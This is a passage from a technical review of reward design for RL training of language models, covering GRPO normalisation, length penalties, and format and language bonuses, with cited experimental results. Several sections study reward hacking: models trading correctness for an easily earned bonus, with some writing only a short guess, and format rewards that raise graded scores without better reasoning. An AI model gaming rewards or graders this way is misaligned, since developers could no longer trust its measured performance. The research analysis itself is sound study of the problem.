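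$$A_i=\frac{-\alpha\,(L_i-\bar L)}{\alpha\,\sigma_L}=-\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

Here L̄ and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. Correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any α above zero. At α = 0, all four advantages are zero.

In practice, developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.000001, these advantages would halve only if α fell to about 0.00000001.

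The weight still matters when a group contains wrong answers. The table gives the advantages of the same four answers when all are correct and when the two middle ones are wrong and get a reward of 0.

| Group | α = 0.0002 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 200- and 300-token answers wrong | 1.06, −1.00, −1.00, 0.94 | 1.35, −0.96, −0.96, 0.58 |
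| All four correct, mean subtracted but no division | 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.03 | 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15 |

In the mixed group, the advantage gap between the 100-token and 400-token answers is 0.13 at the lower weight (α = 0.0002) and 0.77 at the higher one. In the all-correct group, it is 2.68 at both weights. At the lower weight, the preference for the shorter answer is therefore about 21 times as strong when the other two answers are also correct.

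GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so squared advantages average 1 in every group with unequal rewards. A tiny length penalty meant only to break ties can therefore influence the update as strongly in an all-correct group as correctness does in a mixed one. The division magnifies the penalty most when the penalty is small and the lengths are similar.

The effect also grows as the model improves. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time does so in 66%.

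In groups where every answer was correct, GRPO's normalisation would have produced the same advantages with α at 0.01 as with α at 0.2. This may help explain why Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered MATH-500 accuracy in the 800-step GRPO experiment even with α at 0.01.

An ungated penalty causes a similar problem in groups where every answer is wrong. The model then gets a full-strength signal to write shorter wrong answers, however small α is. A gated penalty produces no update from those groups.

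### Filtering out the all-correct groups

Chang and colleagues studied this problem while designing a length penalty for only part of the reasoning. In four reasoning models, nearly 45% of the reasoning came after the final answer first appeared, and most of it rechecked the answer without changing it. Their reward for a correct answer is therefore 1, minus α for each token after the answer first appears. The reward for a wrong answer is 0.

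To keep α effective, Chang and colleagues trained with DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. In the remaining groups, the difference between right and wrong answers normally accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a larger α produces a stronger preference for short answers. The filter has to check correctness, because the length penalty makes rewards differ within all-correct groups, and a filter that discarded only groups with equal rewards would keep them.

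A drawback of filtering is that it removes the easy problems on which the model could most safely write less. To keep those problems, a developer can instead subtract the mean without dividing, as in the last row of the table, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as DLER does. A batch normally contains wrong answers, so its standard deviation doesn't shrink in proportion to α.

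The experiments don't isolate the effect of the filter. Under ordinary GRPO, Chang and colleagues compared weights of 0.0002 and 0.0005 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller weight gave a 4.0% larger gain in accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. The weight therefore still affected the overall results, as expected if many groups are mixed.

DAPO trained much faster than GRPO. With the larger weight, GRPO took 600 steps to make responses as short as DAPO did in 50. The cancellation can't explain this, because it strengthens the length signal in groups that GRPO keeps and DAPO discards. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to DAPO's graded penalty near the token limit, which is separate from its filtering of groups.

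### Wrong answers lower the length baseline

Mixed groups have been blamed for a different problem. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, consider a group of G answers of which n are correct. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − αL, and a wrong one earns 0. After subtracting the group mean, but before any division, a correct answer has an advantage of

$$A_i=\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)-\alpha\left(L_i-\frac{n}{G}\,\bar L_C\right)$$

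where L̄_C is the average length of the correct answers. The formula compares each correct answer with only a fraction n/G of that average, because the wrong answers contribute zeros. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and only correct answers receive a length penalty, with α = 0.0001 per token. The correct answers average 4,000 tokens, but the length baseline is only 1,000 because it averages over all eight answers and counts the incorrect ones as zero. Even the shorter correct answer is therefore treated as 2,000 tokens too long. The two correct answers get advantages of 0.55 and 0.35, whereas a 4,000-token baseline would give them 0.85 and 0.65.

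Dilution reduces the advantage that both correct answers have over the wrong ones. It doesn't strengthen the preference for the shorter correct answer, because the gap between the two is 0.20 either way. The reduction comes from the reward itself, which gives a correct answer of 4,000 tokens only 0.6. For rewards that depend on one answer at a time, subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction of the expected update, as Bay and Yearick also note. Removing the dilution therefore changes the objective rather than correcting an error in how GRPO optimises the original one.

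Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. For a correct answer the total is

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\alpha\,\frac{n}{G}\left(s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\in C,\,j\ne i}s_j\right)$$

Here A^acc is the answer's correctness minus the average correctness of the other answers, and C is the set of correct answers. The score s rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer relative to the other correct ones. Wrong answers receive only A^acc. The length terms sum to zero over the correct answers, so they don't change the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers. The factor n/G weakens the length term on hard problems. Because DDCA doesn't divide the result by the group's standard deviation, α keeps its effect even when every answer is correct.

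The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Each entry gives accuracy and average token count, and the last column also covers MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| RLOO, no length term | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
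| GRPO with a linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

DDCA matched the accuracy of training without a length term and used about a fifth fewer tokens. The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where accuracy was 9 points lower than with RLOO and responses shrank to 421 tokens. With a stronger starting model, the gap was 10 points and responses shrank to 224 tokens. Dilution should do the most harm on hard problems, where few answers are correct. The large loss on GSM8K therefore fits the cancellation of α better than dilution, though the training problems came from harder competitions.

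Peng and colleagues also tested a version of DDCA that calculates length advantages over the whole group. Its answers on AIME 2025 were longer than those of full DDCA, at 11,111 tokens compared with 9,616. They should have been shorter if dilution makes the penalty too strong. Accuracy was 25.4%, compared with 26.5% for full DDCA, a difference of about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test.

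Arithmetic may be part of the explanation. DDCA compares a correct answer with the n − 1 other correct ones, which multiplies the differences in s by n/(n − 1), or by 2 when n is 2. If the diluted version averages over all seven other answers, it multiplies the differences by only 8/7, so DDCA would apply more length pressure.

Removing the factor n/G had a larger effect on accuracy, lowering the AIME 2025 score to 21.9%, the same as before training. Responses averaged 8,992 tokens. DDCA's accuracy on hard problems therefore seems to depend more on easing the penalty on those problems than on removing the dilution.

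### A length effect without a length term

GRPO in its original form also averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token of response i therefore carries a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

When half the answers in a group are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. Each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token right answer and 0.0025 in a 400-token one, so training reinforces the short answer more strongly. For wrong answers the weights are −0.01 and −0.0025, so training discourages the long answer less. Dividing by length therefore pushes right answers to be shorter and wrong answers to be longer.

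This is a property of the update, because the reward contains no length at all. No fixed reward could reproduce it either. In a large group, and apart from a factor that all the answers share, the update is the one that undivided training would make on a reward of

$$\frac{R-p}{|y|}$$

where R is 1 or 0 and p is the policy's current success rate. This implied reward changes whenever p does. Once every answer to a prompt is right, the advantages are zero and the length effect disappears. The division can therefore influence whether training ends with long or short correct answers, although the stated reward treats them equally.

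In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the effect small in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They found a larger effect in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Clipping in GSPO removes more wrong answers than right ones from the update, so the pressure to shorten right answers dominates. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with both methods and changed only the loss, responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO.

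Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. The table compares it with GSPO on two text models.

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO and LUSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, GSPO and LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611, 3,940 | 11.8%, 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757, 11,014 | 76.7%, 83.6% |

Both methods had the same reward penalty of up to 0.3 near the token limit, so the roughly 50% to 60% difference in length comes from the update. The training data mattered too, since adding harder mathematics problems prevented the collapse under GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues also compared LUSPO with GRPO on the vision-language model, where LUSPO averaged 45.6% and GRPO 44.0%.

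Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, avoids the effect by dividing every response's loss by the same constant. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. DAPO achieves a similar result by giving every token in the batch equal weight.

### Length measured against the group

Some length rewards, including those of Kimi k1.5 and GR³, compare each answer with the others in its group. Each answer then affects the other answers' rewards as well as its own, so subtracting the group mean can bias the expected update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that the expected update then doesn't generally follow the stated objective, the average reward of the group.

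The true gradient adds an answer's effect on its own reward to its total effect on the rewards of the other answers in its group. In a group of K answers, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation instead subtracts 1/(K − 1) of that total effect, so it favours an answer for lowering the other answers' rewards.

The paper's experiments concern diverse responses and matching the distribution of human opinions, and they include no length reward. But the theorem also applies to length. Suppose each answer's reward is its correctness minus

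$$\alpha\,(L_i-\bar L)$$

These terms sum to zero in every group, so the group's average reward depends only on accuracy. Taken literally, the objective is no higher for short answers than for long ones of equal accuracy.

A length penalty measured from the group mean still favours shorter answers, even though it sums to zero across the group. With four answers and α at 0.001, lengthening one answer by 40 tokens raises the mean length by 10 tokens. That answer's reward falls by 0.03 and each of the other three rises by 0.01, so its reward falls by 0.04 relative to each of theirs. A plain penalty of 0.001 per token produces the same relative change. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which turns the plain penalty −αL into −α(L − L̄), the same term.

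GR³ has a similar gap between objective and update. Its penalty depends only on relative length, so if a model is always right, halving the length of every answer leaves its average reward unchanged. Uneven lengths raise the average slightly. With α at 0.33, two correct answers of equal length each earn 0.75, but they average 0.76 if one is three times as long as the other. Training still shortens answers because the update compares rewards within each group, where shorter correct answers score higher.

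This helps a developer who wants short answers. The paper's corrected method, Team-GRPO, follows the true gradient of the group's average reward, so under it the length term α(L − L̄) would put no pressure on length. With other group-dependent rewards, GRPO's departure from that gradient does harm. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce the spread of survey answers in different countries, with two sampled answers per question. GRPO made the model concentrate on the most common answer, raising the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

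### Standardisation can change what a reward elicits

Dividing by the standard deviation can change the objective even without a length term. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick explain that GRPO in large groups maximises the average over prompts of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of the success rate p itself. The curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so problems that the model almost always or almost never solves count for more. On the 215,608 problems, the division raises the share of the training signal from such extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Because the curve always rises with p, a policy that could treat each problem separately would have the same optimum. A real network may trade accuracy on one problem for accuracy on another, and the division changes the terms of that trade.

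The change matters more when a reward is meant to elicit honest probabilities. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast events using proper scoring rules, which give the highest expected reward for stating one's true probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this property if the rewards vary more under one outcome than another. In large groups, it weights each outcome by its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the standard deviation of the rewards is twice as large when it doesn't happen, the update pulls the forecast towards 82%.

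Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. With a logarithmic score as the reward, the division raised the Brier score, an error measure for probabilities, from 0.687 to 0.779. The two models made about the same number of invalid forecasts, so formatting errors don't explain the difference. They also picked the most likely outcome about equally well. The higher error came mainly from probabilities that had become too extreme.

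When all the answers in a group are about equally good, their graded quality scores have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it also magnifies random differences between the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the division for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*.

### When the choice makes little difference

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found only small differences in accuracy between normalisation methods. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps with four variants of GRPO, using two random seeds for each. One variant divided by a constant instead of the response length. Dr. GRPO did the same and also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The other two changed how the group mean entered the advantage. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to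 53.7%. Dr. GRPO's two runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO.

Hou describes the differences as within the variation between seeds. That is true of Dr. GRPO's lead over the standard run, but the full range is 4 points, while two seeds of the same variant differ by at most 1.8 points.

The setting also left little for normalisation to change. Responses in Hou's longer standard run averaged only about 106 to 136 tokens, so dividing by length could have less effect than it does on reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. The reward depended only on correctness, so there was no penalty weight for normalisation to cancel. Training also discarded groups with equal rewards, so all-correct groups never entered an update.

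## Format and language bonuses

Developers also reward surface features other than length, such as tags around the reasoning or the use of a single language. Nothing cancels such a bonus when the response ends, so it can change the optimal policy. Whether it does depends on how much the required format reduces accuracy.

### DeepSeek-R1's format and language rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that putting R1-Zero's reasoning in tags separates it from the final answer and makes it easier to interpret and analyse. The format reward had the same weight as the correctness reward, so a wrong answer with the tags received the same reward as a right answer without them.

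R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, which made its output hard to read, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. Reasoning with 3% of its words in another language loses 0.03 of that reward.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and published the results in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With the reward, accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. The small loss in coding may be chance, since the supplement plots a single curve for each setting. DeepSeek defends the reward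 because it makes the output more readable and matches human preferences.

### Magistral's reward schedule

Mistral checks the format of a response first. The response must open with the tag that starts the reasoning and contain exactly one pair of tags. After the reasoning, a mathematics response must put its final answer in a box, and a programming response must include a code block labelled with the programming language. A response that fails any of these conditions earns 0, and Mistral doesn't grade its answer. A response that meets them all earns 0.1, plus another 0.9 if the answer is correct.

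Mistral adds a further 0.1 for consistent language. It translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each response, it strips formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then runs the language classifier fastText on each. The response earns the bonus if all three are in the same language. Apart from the small penalty near the length limit, the possible rewards are as follows.

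| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails a format condition | 0 |
| Right format, wrong answer, mixed languages | 0.1 |
| Right format, wrong answer, one language | 0.2 |
| Right format, correct answer, mixed languages | 1.0 |
| Right format, correct answer, one language | 1.1 |

*Magistral* reports that the trained model followed the user's language with minimal switching and kept its performance on reasoning tasks. R1's language reward falls with every foreign word, whereas Mistral's is all or nothing. A classifier that assigns one language to a whole text will probably miss a few stray words.

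### When a bonus changes the optimum

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p when it can choose its own format, and with probability p − Δp in the required format. A correct answer earns 1 and the format earns b. The required format has the higher expected reward when

$$(p-\Delta p)+b>p,\qquad\text{that is, when } b>\Delta p$$

If the required format doesn't reduce accuracy, any positive bonus favours it, but only over equally good answers in the other format. For a model that is right 70% of the time in either format, a bonus of 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 0.8. The KL-regularised optimum still changes, because a bonus b multiplies the odds of the required format by exp(b/β). If the reference policy uses the two formats equally often and β is 0.1, this bonus raises the required format's probability from 50% to 73%.

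Now suppose the required format lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%, so Δp is 0.15. With a bonus of 0.1, the average reward is 0.55 for the required format and 0.60 for the free format, so the best policy uses the free format. With a bonus of 0.2, the average reward for the required format rises to 0.65, so the best policy switches to it and accuracy falls by 15 percentage points.

This test assumes that the model can change its format at will but not its correctness. A policy that could assign any probability to any response would write a correct answer in the required format whenever one existed.

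R1-Zero's format bonus of 1 is so large that using the tags would earn more reward even if it cut accuracy from 100% to 1%, since 1.01 is more than 1. The bonus is harmless only because putting tags around the reasoning probably reduces accuracy very little. R1's language reward is much less extreme. Making 3% of the words foreign raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points. In Mistral's schedule, a correct answer adds 0.9 and mixing languages loses 0.1, so mixing raises the expected reward only if it increases that chance by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points.

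### Hard prompts and early training

When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, only format can distinguish them. This happens often early in training and on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets no correct answer in 66% of groups of eight samples.

When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the size of the format bonus, as it does with a length penalty when every answer is correct. If two of eight wrong answers have the right format, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.001. This teaches the format quickly, which helps if the model can't yet produce it but does harm if the easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop working on the problem.

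*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this changes the b > Δp test. In its model, the first behaviour always earns the bonus but never gives a correct answer, the second gives a correct answer with probability ρ but never earns the bonus, and the third earns nothing. Switching from the second behaviour to the first loses ρ in expected correctness reward, so the test predicts that training will favour the first when b exceeds ρ. The table shows the largest bonus, relative to a correctness reward of 1, at which training still settles on the second behaviour.

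| Chance of success, ρ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts by mostly seeking correct answers | GRPO, policy starts by mostly seeking the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Training follows the test exactly without the division. The division raises the largest safe bonus on easy problems and lowers it on hard ones. In the bottom right entry, even a bonus of 0.001 won. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so there may be no positive bonus that is safe for all of them.

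Mistral divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch rather than of each group, so its 0.1 bonuses usually stay small relative to the correctness reward. It discards a group only if all its rewards are equal, so a group of wrong answers that differ in format or language still enters the update.

### A bonus compared with a requirement

A developer can also reward only correct answers in the required format, so that wrong answers gain nothing from good formatting. But training then favors that format however much it lowers accuracy, as long as the model sometimes answers correctly in it, because a correct answer in any other format earns nothing.

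A strict format requirement also makes learning slow to start. If a model uses the format 1% of the time and solves 10% of the problems, and the two are independent, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses contain a rewarded one. A separate format bonus gives the model something to learn from in about 8% of groups. Mistral's schedule combines the bonus with the requirement. It gives 0.1 for the format and counts correctness only if the format is right.

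Another option is to pay the bonus only on correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a correct answer in the right format earns 1 + b, the format wins when

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p}<\frac{b}{1+b}$$

When b is 0.1, the best policy gives up at most 9% of the success rate to earn the bonus. On a problem with a 10% success rate, that is less than 1 percentage point. An additive bonus of 0.1 would make it worth giving up almost all of the 10%.

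Li and colleagues compared these designs in training, although their bonuses rewarded brevity, negative answers and fast programs rather than format. In mathematics, one bonus rewarded answers under 200 tokens and the other rewarded negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct. Before training, the rate was 14.0% for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger.

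| Reward | Brevity, Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answer, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Correctness and bonus, equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the bonus | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Both required | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Bonus only on correct answers | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

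With the brevity bonus, most of the damaged models wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. Requiring both properties was no safer than adding them, because brevity greatly reduces accuracy on these problems. Tags around the reasoning should reduce it far less, so these results show how much harm an easily earned bonus can do, rather than the effect of a typical format bonus. Giving the bonus only for correct answers kept most or all of the accuracy. With the brevity bonus, it also shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

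### Training on format alone

A format reward can raise measured accuracy even when correct answers earn no extra reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave a reward of 1 to any response with something in the answer box. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 71.4% after 150 steps, but was down to 63.2% after 300, a net gain of 13.8 points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

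On AIME 2024, the format reward added 10.3 points and rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards, including random rewards and rewards for wrong answers, changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the format reward, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a habit of writing Python while reasoning, although the models could not run it. The table shows this habit on MATH-500 before training and how accuracy changed when the researchers made each response begin with a sentence proposing to use Python.

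| Model | Responses with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Effect of the opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

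Format training raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that contained Python to over 90%. Without any training, adding one opening sentence improved the model about as much as 300 steps of format training. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping this model. OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy with the unrestricted format reward but gained 8.9 points with the restricted one.

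The closed form implies that a bonus makes any feature positively correlated with the bonus more common, just as a length penalty makes any feature positively correlated with length less common. So if Qwen2.5-Math's Python solutions end in a box more often than its other solutions, rewarding the box makes Python more common. Accuracy then rises or falls depending on whether the model reasons better with Python.

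### Why model families differ

Researchers still dispute the cause of these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations, mainly for the finding that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues attribute that gain to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has. This explanation is less necessary for a format reward, because it gives the model information about which responses to prefer.

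Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that rewards unrelated to reasoning, including format-only ones, lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training problems do not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems.

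The third explanation is that stronger models benefit regardless of family, and some researchers have found gains in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two starting models trained on identical responses with identical random rewards changed by different amounts, which supports the view that the starting model matters. The paper proposes that such training helps when the model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt. This would also explain why a format reward can help one model and harm another.

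### Learning to be graded and learning to solve

A program that looks for an answer in a box marks a correct answer wrong if the box is missing. Measured accuracy is therefore

$$\text{share of answers the grader can read}\times\text{accuracy among those answers}$$

If a model boxes 80% of its answers and 60% of the boxed ones are right, it scores 48%. Training it to box every answer could raise the score to 60% without making it better at mathematics.

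Shao and colleagues' results probably reflect both effects. They told Qwen2.5-Math to box its answers but did not tell the other models to, so format training could have taught those models the answer format the grader required. Qwen2.5-7B improved with the format reward even though it used Python, its weaker way of reasoning, no less often. Boxing more of its answers is a plausible source of the gain.

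For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the experiment without Python suggests that putting answers in the box was not the main source of the accuracy gain. The model still learned to use the box under the restricted reward, but its accuracy did not improve. That reward also discouraged the model's better way of reasoning, which may have offset a gain from readable answers. A direct test would compare the share of readable answers, and the accuracy among them, before and after training.

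The measured gain also depends on the baseline prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same project, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, more than the final gain from format training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompts that include worked examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning before it counts as improving reasoning, since these prompts require no training.

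### Format credit for invalid content

A format check can also reward unusable output. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools by writing a function name and its parameters in JSON, a standard data format. Their format reward gives 1 point for the right tags in the right order, even if the JSON between them is invalid. Three other rewards score the function name, parameter names and parameter values, and their total ranges from −3 to 3.

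A call with invalid JSON loses all 3 content points, so it earns −2 with the right tags and −3 without them. A valid call with every detail wrong also earns −2 with the right tags. Both scores are far below the 4 points for a perfect call, so the format bonus doesn't change which response is optimal. But if every response in a group has invalid JSON, training can only reward the tags. The problem is worse when the reference answer needs no tool call, because the content rewards are then all zero and a well-formatted reply earns the maximum reward whatever it contains.

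### Normalising several rewards together

GRPO normally adds the rewards before dividing by the standard deviation of the total. If one reward varies much more than the others, it dominates that standard deviation and shrinks the advantage from every other reward. In Hu and colleagues' example with three rewards, the one with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the total variance, although it is only weakly related to the other two. In another example, a one-point difference in total reward gives an advantage of 0.44 when one reward's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.18 when it is 5. A format bonus can therefore have almost no effect in a group where another reward varies widely, and its full effect in a group where no other reward varies.

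CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward but divides it by a number that depends only on the correlations between the rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_l (R_{l,i}-\bar R_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}}$$

Here R_{l,i} is the weighted l-th reward of response i, R̄_l is that reward's group mean, and ρ_{lm} is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group. A reward that doesn't vary within the group drops out of the denominator. Every response in a group has the same denominator, so dividing by it changes the group's influence relative to other groups but keeps the balance between format and correctness within the group as the developer set it.

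The formula also limits the effect of small bonuses on hard prompts. Suppose format has a weight of 0.05, as in Hu and colleagues' coding reward, and is the only reward that varies among eight responses. The denominator is then 1. If two of the responses have the right format, each gets an advantage of 0.0375, compared with 1.73 under GRPO.

Normalising each reward separately before adding them cancels the developer's weights, so a format bonus of 0.05 counts as much as a correctness reward of 1 whenever both vary. Li and colleagues tested a method of this kind, MO-GRPO, with the brevity bonus on Qwen3-1.7B. The trained model solved 15.1% of the problems, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. Weights applied after the normalisation would keep their effect.

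In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, CorrGRPO raised average accuracy over GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points, depending on model size. For tool calls with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of fully correct calls rose from 63.4% to 67.6%, a difference of about three test examples. Combining CorrGRPO with each of three other training methods changed average coding accuracy by −0.7, +0.2 and +1.3 points. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the format reward.

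### The case for treating format as part of the goal

Developers want output that people can read and programs can parse. A program can't run a tool call with invalid JSON, and a user may not be able to follow reasoning that switches languages. A format or language bonus can therefore be treated as part of the objective. On this view, the developer intends the bonus to shift the optimum towards the required format or language, and removing it for that reason would make the objective a worse description of what the developer wants.

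The size of the bonus then determines how much accuracy the developer trades for the rewarded behavior. With Mistral's bonus of 0.1, consistent language is worth about 11 percentage points of accuracy. With R1-Zero's format bonus, the tags are worth more than any amount of accuracy, a tradeoff few developers would choose deliberately. DeepSeek's slight loss in coding performance may be worth accepting if users read the reasoning, but it is harder to justify if only a program reads the final code.

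This defence applies only to the property the developer cares about, and the reward may check a different one. For example, users of a tool-calling model need valid JSON, but Hu and colleagues' format reward checks only the tags around it. Tags that exist only to help the grader are also harder to defend, since a more tolerant grader could find the answer without them.
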